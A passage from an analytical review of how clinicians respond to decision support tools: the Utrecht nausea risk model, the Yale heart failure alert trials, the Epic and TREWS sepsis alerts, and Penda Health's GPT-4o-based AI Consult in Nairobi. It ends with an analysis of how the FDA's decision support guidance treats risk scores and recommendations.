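Changes over time are the most serious rival explanation. Surgical technique, pain relief and staff can all change between periods, and in a before-after study any improvement they bring would look like an effect of the software. Kappen and colleagues reply that the recommendation is a plausible cause because both the extra treatment and the fall in sickness were concentrated in high-risk patients. This is evidence against a general improvement that helped everyone equally, but weaker evidence against the possibility that the department had become more interested in preventing nausea, since its anaesthetists would probably have concentrated on high-risk patients then too.

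The attending physicians had a specific reason for such an interest, since 34 of the 42 in the before-after study had taken part in the randomised trial and received its results. An anaesthetist who learns that two years of showing percentages has not reduced sickness might conclude that one more drug is not enough and start giving two. How far this distorts the comparison depends on when they learned the results. If they knew before the usual-care period began, the knowledge would have affected both periods and its effect would have largely cancelled out. If they learned later, or took time to change their habits, some of the effect would have appeared to come from the recommendation.

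The study could also underestimate the effect a recommendation would have in a hospital that had never used the model. Some of these anaesthetists had already seen the model's percentages for up to two years, so their "usual care" may have included what they had learned from them. That would have left less for a recommendation to improve.

The patients also differed. About a third of those in the randomised trial went home the same day, and outpatient surgery has a much lower predicted risk of nausea. The later study included only inpatients, so a larger share of its patients could probably have benefited. This can't be the whole explanation, because showing the percentage alone had little effect even among the highest-risk patients in the earlier trial.

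It is also possible that only the number of drugs mattered, not the form of the output. If the recommendation worked by getting anaesthetists to give enough antiemetics, a hospital might get the same benefit by teaching its staff to give more or by giving two drugs to every inpatient. A recommendation to give too few drugs would achieve nothing, even if anaesthetists always followed it. Directiveness could still have an effect, because telling anaesthetists to give three drugs may be the easiest way to get them from one to three, but the benefit would then be partly due to the number set in the guideline.

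Kappen and colleagues (2018) described their work as the first comparison of an assistive and a directive format of one model in a single setting, and said it demonstrated that the directive format had a greater impact on both practice and patients. "Demonstrated" is too strong, because they compared a randomised trial with an unrandomised study of different patients at a different time. The recommendation probably did help, since treatment and outcomes changed together and in the expected patients, but how much of the benefit came from it is much less certain.

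The later study *Automated feedback modestly improves perioperative treatment adherence of postoperative nausea and vomiting* followed 57,401 adults at a university-affiliated hospital from 2015 to 2017. Anaesthesia staff first received emails about nausea among their own past patients, and later daily emails before operations with recommendations based on each patient's risk. As the title indicates, adherence to the recommended treatment improved only modestly. An email read before an operation is easier to forget than advice on the screen during it, so the effect of a recommendation may depend heavily on when and where clinicians see it.

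### Two kinds of alert in heart failure

Researchers at Yale have tested both a risk estimate and drug recommendations for heart failure, in separate randomised trials. In the REVeAL-HF trial, Ahmad, Desai and colleagues randomly assigned 3,124 inpatients to usual care or to an alert that gave their clinicians the patient's estimated risk of dying within a year (*Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure*, 2022). According to The Hospitalist, the alert appeared while clinicians were entering orders and included a colour-coded bar that ran from very low to very high risk. It also prompted clinicians to rate the estimate as appropriate, too high or too low, or to answer that they were not sure.

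The alert had no detectable effect. Among patients whose clinicians saw it, 38.9% were readmitted within 30 days or died within a year, compared with 39.3% under usual care. Prescriptions of heart failure drugs at discharge, implanted defibrillators and referrals to palliative care did not differ significantly either. Clinicians who saw the alert referred 15.6% of their high-risk patients to palliative care, compared with 23.4% for clinicians who did not see it. This difference could be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction to the intended effect.

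Most of these alerts gave clinicians little reason to act. AJMC's *Heart Failure Prognosis Not Improved by Risk Score Prediction* (2022) reports that 25.1% of patients had a very low predicted risk and 48.7% a low one, so about three-quarters of the estimates were below 15%. Only about 6% of patients were in the two highest categories. A clinician who reads "low risk" might reasonably leave the treatment as it is. Even a high estimate doesn't show which drug is missing. The choice of drugs depends partly on the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, and only 23% of the patients had an ejection fraction of 40% or less.

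The later PROMPT-HF trial used a far more directive alert, for outpatients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less who were not yet taking all four recommended drug classes. According to the American College of Cardiology's *PROMPT-HF Trial* (2022), the alert appeared when clinicians opened the order screen. It listed the patient's ejection fraction, blood pressure, heart rate and recent blood results, highlighted the missing drug classes, noted allergies and linked to an order form for the missing drugs. The researchers randomised 100 clinicians, who treated 1,310 patients.

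Within 30 days, 25.7% of patients in the alert group had started at least one more drug class, compared with 18.7% in the other group (relative risk 1.41, 1.03 to 1.93). That is one additional patient for every 14 whose clinicians received alerts. Nearly three-quarters of the patients in the alert group who started another class would probably have done so without the alerts. Emergency visits and hospital admissions did not differ between the groups, but 30 days is a short time in which to expect a difference.

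Comparing these trials does not establish that recommendations change prescribing and probabilities don't, because the alerts differed in content as well as form. The PROMPT-HF alert gave no risk estimate and based its recommendations on which drugs the patient was missing, so adding a sentence to the REVeAL-HF output would not have been enough to make it directive. Testing the effect of removing the recommendation from the PROMPT-HF alert would require a version that listed the patient's ejection fraction and current drugs and left the clinician to notice which drugs were missing.

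The design of PROMPT-HF also favoured a positive result. Every patient had a gap in treatment that the clinician could fill, and the main outcome was whether the clinician did so. The trial included only clinicians who saw many such patients, which Ghazi, Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Three investigators worked for the drug company AstraZeneca, and I.M. Matters' *EHR alerts may help boost guideline-directed therapy for heart failure* (2022) describes the trial as industry-funded. In REVeAL-HF, by contrast, the researchers randomised patients, so one clinician could receive the alert for some patients and not for others. Any general lesson that clinicians took from the alerts would have reduced the difference between the groups, although half of the clinicians saw five alerts or fewer and can't have learned much.

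A third trial from the group, PROMPT-AHF, helps to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the setting. It tested the PROMPT-HF approach in 1,012 patients admitted to hospital with acute heart failure, giving clinicians individual drug recommendations and a link to an order form. The table compares all three trials.

| | REVeAL-HF | PROMPT-HF | PROMPT-AHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Risk of death within a year, with a category | Missing drugs, with a link to order them | Missing drugs, with a link to order them |
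| Setting | Hospital | Outpatient clinics | Hospital |
| Randomised | 3,124 patients | 100 clinicians | 1,012 patients |
| Main outcome | Readmission within 30 days or death within a year | More drug classes at 30 days | More drug classes at discharge |
| Alert group | 38.9% | 25.7% | 34% |
| Usual care | 39.3% | 18.7% | 34% |

The recommendations that worked in clinics had no overall effect in hospital (relative risk 0.95, 0.81 to 1.12). Prescriptions rose for one of the four drug classes, mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists, but this could be chance because several classes were compared. Ahmad, who worked on all three trials, told The Hospitalist that the overall result was "not entirely surprising", because many different clinicians look after a heart failure patient in hospital. A doctor who sees a recommendation to start a long-term drug may leave it to whoever takes over after discharge.

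This weakens the case that REVeAL-HF failed because it lacked a recommendation. Its alert also went to hospital clinicians, and a directive alert in the same setting also failed to change prescribing overall. Ahmad and colleagues concluded from REVeAL-HF that an "information-alone approach" has limited utility, but Ahmad also acknowledged that many clinicians may have paid little or no attention to the alert. If they dismissed it unread, we can learn little from the trial about how they use a probability. The term "information alone" may also not be quite accurate, since the trial's registration, in a copy on MedPath, planned for the alert to include links to treatment guidelines.

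### Trials that compare forms directly

Good comparisons are also scarce outside nausea and heart failure. Sanders and colleagues screened 12,511 titles and abstracts for randomised trials that compared care with and without a diagnostic prediction rule, and found 27, covering 14 conditions. The rule was directive in 25 of them, and the two non-directive trials are too few for a sensible comparison of the two forms, even an indirect one. Only three of the 27 trials had a patient outcome as their main measure. Twelve measured a decision, such as whether the doctor prescribed an antibiotic.

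The trials show that directive rules can change decisions. In five trials on sore throat, patients whose doctors used a rule were somewhat less likely to get antibiotics (relative risk 0.86, 0.75 to 0.99). For suspected appendicitis, five trials found no clear reduction in unnecessary operations (0.68, 0.43 to 1.08). Sanders and colleagues judged 20 of the 27 trials to be at high or unclear risk of bias on at least three of the six criteria they checked. They also distinguished trials in which clinicians could override the rule from those in which they had to follow it. A mandatory rule may be good for patients, but a trial of one doesn't measure how much weight clinicians give to advice, because they have no choice about following it.

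The review covers trials up to September 2016 and leaves out prognostic models such as the Utrecht one. It also required a comparison group without the rule, so it would have missed a trial that only compared two forms of a rule. Still, Kappen and colleagues knew of no such trial in 2018, and later trials seem to have varied other features. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices With the Practical Robust Implementation and Sustainability Model* compared two designs of an alert, both meant to get clinicians to prescribe beta-blockers for heart failure. BETTER CARE-HF, which MDedge describes, randomised 180 cardiologists in the New York area and tested patient-specific alerts to prescribe a mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist. Its pilot study, registered on MedPath, compared a pop-up alert with an inbox message. These trials can show how to deliver a recommendation, but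 not whether the clinician needed one.

A direct trial in Utrecht would be feasible. All the anaesthetists would see the percentage, and half would also see a recommendation. If sickness was 41% with the percentage alone and 36% with the recommendation added, researchers would need about 1,480 independent patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 200 patients per anaesthetist and the ICC of 0.02 from the earlier trial, the design effect is about 5, so each group would need roughly 7,400 patients and 37 anaesthetists, making the trial somewhat larger than the original. If the recommendation's true effect were as large as the before-after study suggests, a quarter of that number would be enough, but with only nine anaesthetists per group, the result would depend too much on each one's habits.

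Kappen and colleagues suggest designs in which each clinician works both with and without the software, which would reduce that dependence. Anaesthetists could begin with usual care, then see the percentage, and later the recommendation, switching on randomly chosen dates. The recommendation would come last because an anaesthetist who has followed "give three antiemetics" for a year will remember it when the screen goes back to showing "77%". Random dates would also separate the effect of the recommendation from changes over time, which the before-after study could not do.

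## Deployed systems in hospital records and clinicians' accounts

Hospitals often install decision support without running a trial of it, but the software records how clinicians use it. A log may show when an alert appeared, whether anyone opened it and what the clinician ordered next. These logs cover far more patients than experiments with vignettes do, and they record decisions clinicians made while running a ward. However, the logs rarely include a comparison group, and they don't show why a clinician ignored an alert. Clinicians can give some of the reasons in interviews and surveys, as far as they remember and understand their own decisions.

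### Responses to sepsis alerts

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic patient record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018 and a revised version in 2022. Both produce a score from 0 to 100, recalculated every 15 minutes, and alert clinicians when it crosses a threshold. The score is an assistive output and the alert is a flag, so each hospital must decide how its staff should respond. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives Epic's own count of 731 hospitals using the revised version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the original.

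Wong and colleagues tested the revised model on 227,091 patient visits and admissions at four American health systems. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, or roughly three to seven false alarms for every correct one. The threshold was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. A score of 20 would therefore set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, and a doctor who moved between them couldn't interpret it the same way at both, as she could a 20% risk.

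An alert also has to arrive before the clinician acts. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, where staff received alerts from the original version. The median warning time was 0 minutes, so about half of the alerts came no earlier than the sepsis. The revised version did better. When it correctly predicted sepsis, it typically crossed the threshold before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test, by 1.4 to 7.1 hours depending on the health system.

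Evidence on how clinicians respond to Epic's sepsis alerts is limited. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023. The figure doesn't show how many patients were treated by clinicians who had noticed the sepsis themselves and saw no point in acknowledging the alert.

After an alert from TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System developed at Johns Hopkins, the clinician is meant to enter an evaluation of the patient on the system's own page. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS's developers responded to clinicians' feedback by making the software wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone. Across 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of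 them, including 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours.

The gap between 89% and 13% doesn't measure how much more clinicians relied on TREWS, because entering an evaluation and acknowledging an alert are different actions, and the hospitals, staff and training also differed. TREWS alerts also seem to have been right more often, which gives clinicians a reason to open the next one. The commentary credits the involvement of nurses and intensive care doctors in designing TREWS, but its authors accept that the difference has no single cause.

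The TREWS figures also show why a raw override rate is a poor measure of reliance. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated. A hospital that counted the other 62% as overrides would conclude that its clinicians usually rejected the software's advice, even though many of them had probably recognised a false alarm.

### Quick answers and survival

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, reports that hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, another review, reports an 18.2% relative reduction in mortality and says antibiotics were started 1.85 hours sooner. If both mortality figures describe the same comparison, about 15% of patients died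 when clinicians acted within three hours, compared with about 18% when the alert was left unaddressed.

The commentary calls this research a trial, but *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* classes it as a cohort study, in which researchers follow patients without randomly assigning them to groups. All the patients in the mortality comparison had an alert, but they differed in how quickly someone responded to it, which depends on the patient and the ward as well as the software.

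A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 1,000 patients with sepsis trigger an alert, and that clinicians' responses to it have no effect on survival. Half the patients have obvious symptoms, and 10% of them die. The other half have vague symptoms, and 20% of them die. Clinicians respond within three hours for 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the vague ones. The quick-response group then has 400 patients with obvious symptoms and 200 with vague ones, of whom 80 die (13.3%). The slow-response group has 100 with obvious symptoms and 300 with vague ones, of whom 70 die (17.5%). Mortality is 4.2 percentage points lower in the quick-response group, a bigger gap than the one reported for TREWS.

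Other differences could also make fast responses look more beneficial than they are. A doctor who already suspects sepsis can confirm the alert at once and give antibiotics she was about to order anyway. A well-staffed ward answers alerts quickly and probably does everything else quickly too. If a patient dies in the first hour, clinicians may never answer the alert, and the death then counts against the slow group unless the researchers exclude such cases. But clinicians may also hurry to the patients who look closest to death, which would hide a real benefit. Researchers can adjust for age, blood pressure and whatever else is in the record, but the record may not show how obvious the sepsis was at the bedside.

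A safer approach is to compare patients by whether the alert was switched on, regardless of how clinicians responded. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems* describes a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand that did this. About 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises a study by Scott and colleagues, who switched on a septic shock alert at different sites in random order. The rate of early treatment was 39.0% in one condition and 38.9% in the other, and the time to antibiotics did not materially change.

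The same review describes a way to get a fair comparison from ordinary records. Gallo and colleagues studied a deterioration score that, above a set threshold, prompted a nurse and a doctor to meet about the patient. Patients just above and just below the threshold should be almost equally ill, so a sudden difference between them probably comes from the alert and the meeting. At the threshold, the rate of escalation in care was 10.4 percentage points lower for patients who triggered the alert. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, and the study can't separate the effect of the score from that of the instruction to meet.

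*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, links electronic alerts to lower mortality (risk ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.92). Its results on prompt treatment are harder to interpret because the studies measured time to treatment from different starting points. Nine measured it from arrival in the emergency department, six from triage, and one from the alert itself. Measuring from the alert excludes any delay before it, so an alert that came two hours late would not make treatment look slower.

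### AI Consult's coloured warnings

AI Consult is a language-model system that Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built into its patient records. It is designed for clinical officers, who see patients without a doctor after three years of training and a supervised internship. Each time a clinical officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

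The colour determines how hard the advice is to ignore. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still keep her plan. An earlier version gave feedback only when an officer asked for it, and officers used it in about 60% of visits.

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from January to April 2025. The comparison covers 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, diagnostic errors were 16.0% less common with the tool (6.9% to 24.2%) and treatment errors were 12.7% less common (6.8% to 18.3%). Calculated from the published figures, diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the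 tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its authors work there.

The study's most useful feature for measuring reliance is what Penda calls shadow mode, in which the software also ran for clinicians without access and logged the warnings they would have seen. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, so seeing the warnings made little difference. By the end, the share was about 20% for clinicians with the tool and still about 40% for the others. Without shadow mode, Penda would have known that about 80% of visits with the tool ended without an unresolved red warning, but not that about 60% did so even when clinicians couldn't see the warnings.

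Penda achieved the improvement by making the software faster, adjusting its prompts, coaching clinicians, sending them their own rates of unresolved red warnings and showing them how they ranked against colleagues. In the first month, treatment errors had fallen by only 4.3%, which could be due to chance. Clinicians whose managers watch their rates have a reason to clear red warnings even if they disagree with them, so the later figures reflect both the tool and the management.

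A clinician can also clear some warnings by writing more. For example, missing vital signs trigger a red warning. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. The doctors on the panel rated these notes, so some of the apparent fall in errors may come from better descriptions of the same care.

The table shows how often the panel found errors for each colour of the model's last response. It includes visits in which the clinician couldn't see the colour.

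| Last response | What a clinician with access saw | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | A tick | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | A bell, optional to open | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | A pop-up to acknowledge | 46.2% | 68.1% |

The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment, but error rates for the choice of tests were around 30% whatever the colour. The panel also judged that a third of the treatment plans given a green tick contained an error. A clinician who takes the tick as approval may leave such an error uncorrected, which is a form of automation bias. Penda added the tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would come, so removing it could leave them waiting again.

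### Following the advice and judging the result

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a second test that followed almost at once. Between April and July 2025, a trial in 16 Penda clinics randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, this time with no extra incentives to use it. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it.

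After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), which is in the direction of a benefit, although the raw percentages are in the opposite direction. The adjustment matters because patients were unevenly spread across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

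The researchers also had experts review 1,000 red warnings. The experts rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. More than half of these decisions would not fit a log that records only "accepted" or "overridden". By the experts' standard, under-reliance was common. They considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. At most 195 of those could have been cases of full adherence, so in at least 521, and probably more, the officer had followed the advice only partly or not at all.

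The standard is open to question because the experts judged written records. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) presents the trial as showing better decisions, and the reviewers did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes more highly. But there was no detectable improvement in correct antibiotic use for patients with fever, or in the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure.

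Research in Nigeria suggests that whether a language model's feedback appears to help can depend on who judges it. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had 21 community health workers in Kano draft care plans for 660 patients and revise them after feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated each patient, and the health workers' plans were never used for treatment. For the main ratings, which covered 491 of the patients, the doctors compared the draft and revised plans without knowing which was which.

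The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The doctors who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For 59 patients, chosen because the ratings were especially bad or had changed a lot, academic doctors also reviewed the notes. They thought the feedback had reduced the share of plans with errors by 15.8 points. The clinic doctors put the reduction for the same patients at 3.6 points, which is also compatible with no effect.

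The academic doctors may have known more about long-term risks, particularly from high blood pressure, which accounted for much of the disagreement. The clinic doctors had met the patients and may have had good reason to doubt that aggressive treatment would work. Either way, reviewers who see only notes may credit software for improving them.

The health workers had been told to treat the model's feedback as possibly flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with. This protects patients from bad advice only if the health workers can recognise it. They followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

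### What the Utrecht anaesthetists said

Clinicians' accounts can help explain weak effects like these. When the Utrecht trial of nausea percentages ended, Kappen and colleagues followed their eight interviews with a survey of all 57 anaesthetists in the analysis, and 53 replied. The researchers identified three barriers to using the percentages: anaesthetists did not see nausea as a priority, they made decisions mostly by intuition, and the model did not weigh a drug's benefits against its risks.

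One reason for the low priority was that many patients become sick on the ward, after the anaesthetist has left them. One senior anaesthetist in the usual-care group guessed that perhaps one patient in ten was affected, but the trial's figure for that group was 43%. Another, who had received feedback during the trial, said that they would not otherwise have known that the rate was 40% to 50%.

Several remarks show how intuition replaced the risk percentages. A junior anaesthetist used them to decide on treatment "for a while", then relied on them less and couldn't say why. A senior colleague sometimes noticed only at the end of an operation that the risk had been high.

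Adding a recommendation to the software would not remove the third barrier. One senior anaesthetist refused to give dexamethasone preventively because of its side-effects and doubted that it worked well, while another always gave it to patients with a history of sickness and saw few side-effects. The first would not welcome an instruction to give dexamethasone, and the second would not need one. Interviewees also insisted on making the final decision themselves, and one had no objection to a recommendation "as long as it does not become compulsory".

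In the survey, anaesthetists who had seen the percentages were more favourable towards preventing nausea and more interested in recommendations. Yet those with more favourable attitudes had not given more antiemetics during the trial, and their patients were sick just as often. Stated thresholds were also a poor guide to practice. On joining the trial, the typical anaesthetist in both groups said they gave preventive drugs from a risk of 30%, but some patients with twice that risk received none. Contraindications may explain some of these cases.

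In the trial by Kappen and colleagues, anaesthetists who saw risk percentages gave noticeably more treatment to high-risk patients. These records don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that showing a risk without a recommendation prevents uptake. Both the records and the interviews indicate that the effect was too small to help patients. But the records also show reliance that the anaesthetists couldn't describe, and a researcher with only the interviews might have concluded that they hardly used the percentages.

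### Reasons missing from the records

Penda's logs did not show whether a clinician who left a red warning unresolved had not seen it, had not read it or had disagreed with it. Talking to clinicians and watching them work explained much of what was missing from the logs. Two problems looked like clinicians rejecting advice in the logs. When Penda staff visited the clinics, they found that slow software was delivering many responses too late. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so changing the plan would have meant calling the patient back.

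Some rejections were also reasonable. One clinician complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Others objected that the advice kept changing during a visit or didn't fit Kenyan guidelines. The language model's advice was based on the notes and its prompt, while the clinician knew the patient and what the clinic had in stock.

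Accounts of success are harder to check. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's heart. She said that she would have missed it "on any other day" and credited AI Consult. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, so the child benefited from the referral. But Njeri was estimating when she said she would have missed the sound without the software, and nobody can test that estimate. Researchers can use the records to compare thousands of visits, but the records would probably show this one only as a longer note and a referral.

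Satisfaction surveys are the least reliable guide. All 36 clinicians who answered Penda's survey said AI Consult improved their care, but 21 of the 57 with access did not answer. In Nigeria, the health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, but the doctors who examined those patients saw little or no improvement.

The Nigerian workers also reported an error by the language model in only 0.5% of consultations, but when they left the study, 56% agreed that the model's advice had contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the workers underreported errors during consultations because each report required an explanation. A hospital that requires a written reason for every override could likewise record few overrides because many clinicians have stopped reporting their disagreement.

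## How device rules treat risk scores and recommendations

In the United States, decision support software that the law treats as a medical device may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Whether software counts as a device depends partly on how directive its output is, but the FDA doesn't rank outputs the way clinical researchers do. Under its current guidance, a ranked list of treatments can fall outside the definition of a device, while a percentage alone falls within it.

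### The four criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some software out of the legal definition of a device. Decision support for health professionals counts as non-device decision support only if it meets all four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
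2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support health professionals, or give them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

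Criteria 1 and 2 concern the software's inputs, and in many cases they determine whether it is a device, regardless of how directive its output is. Software that analyses chest X-rays or mammograms is a device whether it names a diagnosis or only highlights a shadow. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but half-hourly readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern.

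Directiveness matters most under criterion 3, the support criterion. The FDA interprets this criterion as excluding software that gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". A list of options meets the criterion even if the software ranks them, as in the FDA's example of prioritised treatments for a patient with glaucoma. Drug interaction warnings, screening reminders, and a flag for low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin also meet it. A sepsis alarm fails because the FDA regards it as a specific diagnostic output or directive.

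For criterion 4, the review criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell users what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how it was built and tested, and which patient data are missing. A list of options without this information is still a device function. In one FDA example, software lists follow-up options after a mammogram but doesn't show which variables influenced the list. It also doesn't describe the women in its training data, such as their breast density, so a doctor can't judge whether the results apply to her patients. The FDA also thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review such information when making urgent decisions, so software for those decisions fails the criterion however well its developer documents it.

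All four criteria depend on the software's intended purpose. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to check that they meet the review criterion, but it doesn't ask them to measure how much clinicians rely on the output.

### How the treatment of risk scores changed

In 2022 the FDA took a much narrower view of the exclusion than in its 2019 draft (Akin Gump, *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*). The draft had offered leniency for some low-risk software, including tools for managing a non-serious condition, even if the professional could not review the basis for the software's output. Arnold & Porter (2022) suggests that the FDA may have dropped this leniency because of concerns about the accuracy of decision support in electronic health records.

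The 2022 guidance also treated a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, so it failed the support criterion even though a figure like "77%" doesn't tell clinicians what to do. The FDA was concerned about automation bias. It thought clinicians were more likely to accept an output without considering other information if it was a single answer rather than a list of options, and a percentage presumably counts as a single answer.

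The FDA replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the new text deletes the statement about risk scores. However, the new text doesn't say that risk scores can meet the support criterion, and a specific output or directive still fails it. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria.

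*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), illustrates the policy with pairs of similar products. Every product in the left-hand column of this table fails the support criterion but benefits from the discretion.

| Device requirements not enforced | Still under FDA oversight | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Fails criterion 4 |
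| Risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Fails criterion 4 |
| One specific antibiotic to consider, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | The same, but also analysing spectroscopy data to diagnose infection | Fails criterion 1 |
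| One care pathway for chronic low back pain | A care pathway for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment | Fails criterion 4 |

A long-term cardiovascular risk score is still a device function, but the FDA has chosen not to regulate it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes the new guidance as allowing software with a single recommendation to count as non-device decision support, but the FDA's text does not provide for this. The difference between a non-device function and an unregulated device function matters to developers because the FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion if it sees a need, as Gonzalez and Newberger point out.

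The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January. The document's history lists no change to the treatment of risk scores, only a "minor correction" that deletes a reference to time-critical decision-making. Gonzalez and Newberger had noticed that the 6 January text removed all but one such reference from the discussion of the support criterion, so the correction probably removed the last one. Faruq and Deoras confirm that the FDA now considers urgency under the review criterion instead. Gonzalez and Newberger think the move makes no practical difference, because time-critical software was already a regulated device. But it helps define the limits of the new discretion, which covers software that fails the support criterion but not software that fails the review criterion.

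Those limits are still vague. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate" or "time critical". The examples put a 24-hour cardiovascular prediction and a 90-day transplant prediction on opposite sides of the line, so a developer with a seven-day prediction has to guess which side it falls on. The phrase "only one option" is also hard to apply to a risk score, because a percentage isn't an option. Faruq and Deoras refer to one clinically appropriate "output", which fits risk scores better, although two good models can give the same patient different probabilities.

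### The Utrecht tool under these criteria

Suppose a company offered American hospitals two versions of the Utrecht nausea model, one showing only the percentage and the other adding a recommendation. The table gives the author's reading of how the guidance would apply to each version, not an FDA ruling.

| Criterion | "77%" | "77%: give three antiemetics" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met: the inputs are facts such as age, smoking and type of surgery | Met, for the same reason |
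| 2. Medical information | Met: clinicians already use these facts to judge the risk of nausea | Met, if the advice comes from accepted guidelines |
| 3. Support | Not met, but enforcement discretion probably applies, as with the long-term cardiovascular score | Not met, and discretion is doubtful because other treatments may also be appropriate |
| 4. Independent review | Probably met, if the company explains the formula and its testing and marks any estimated inputs | Probably met, if the company also explains how it turned the percentage into advice |

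The most uncertain part of this reading is whether the FDA would consider the decision time-critical. The model predicts nausea in the first 24 hours after surgery, and the anaesthetist sees the result during the operation, which resembles the FDA's 24-hour example. But an anaesthetist can usually choose an antiemetic at any point before the operation ends, whereas a doctor who learns that a patient may have a heart attack by tomorrow has to act at once. The model's inputs also don't change from minute to minute. If the FDA did consider the decision time-critical, both versions would fail the review criterion and remain regulated.

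Whether the recommendation qualifies for the FDA's enforcement discretion depends on how strictly the agency interprets "only one option". Anaesthetists in Utrecht disagreed about whether to give dexamethasone at all, so a strict interpretation would exclude the recommendation. The antibiotic example suggests a looser interpretation, since doctors can often choose between several suitable antibiotics.

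The company could also change the wording to "Consider dexamethasone, droperidol or ondansetron". That list would meet the support criterion. The percentage beside it only describes the patient, but it would not meet the criterion and would still need the FDA's discretion.

The Yale heart failure alerts show the same reversal. REVeAL-HF's one-year mortality estimate resembles the lung transplant example, so it would probably fail the support criterion but qualify for enforcement discretion. PROMPT-HF's list of missing drugs resembles an FDA example of non-device software that gives doctors guideline-based treatment options for heart failure. PROMPT-HF was far more directive than REVeAL-HF, but it would probably not be a device if clinicians could review the basis for its list.

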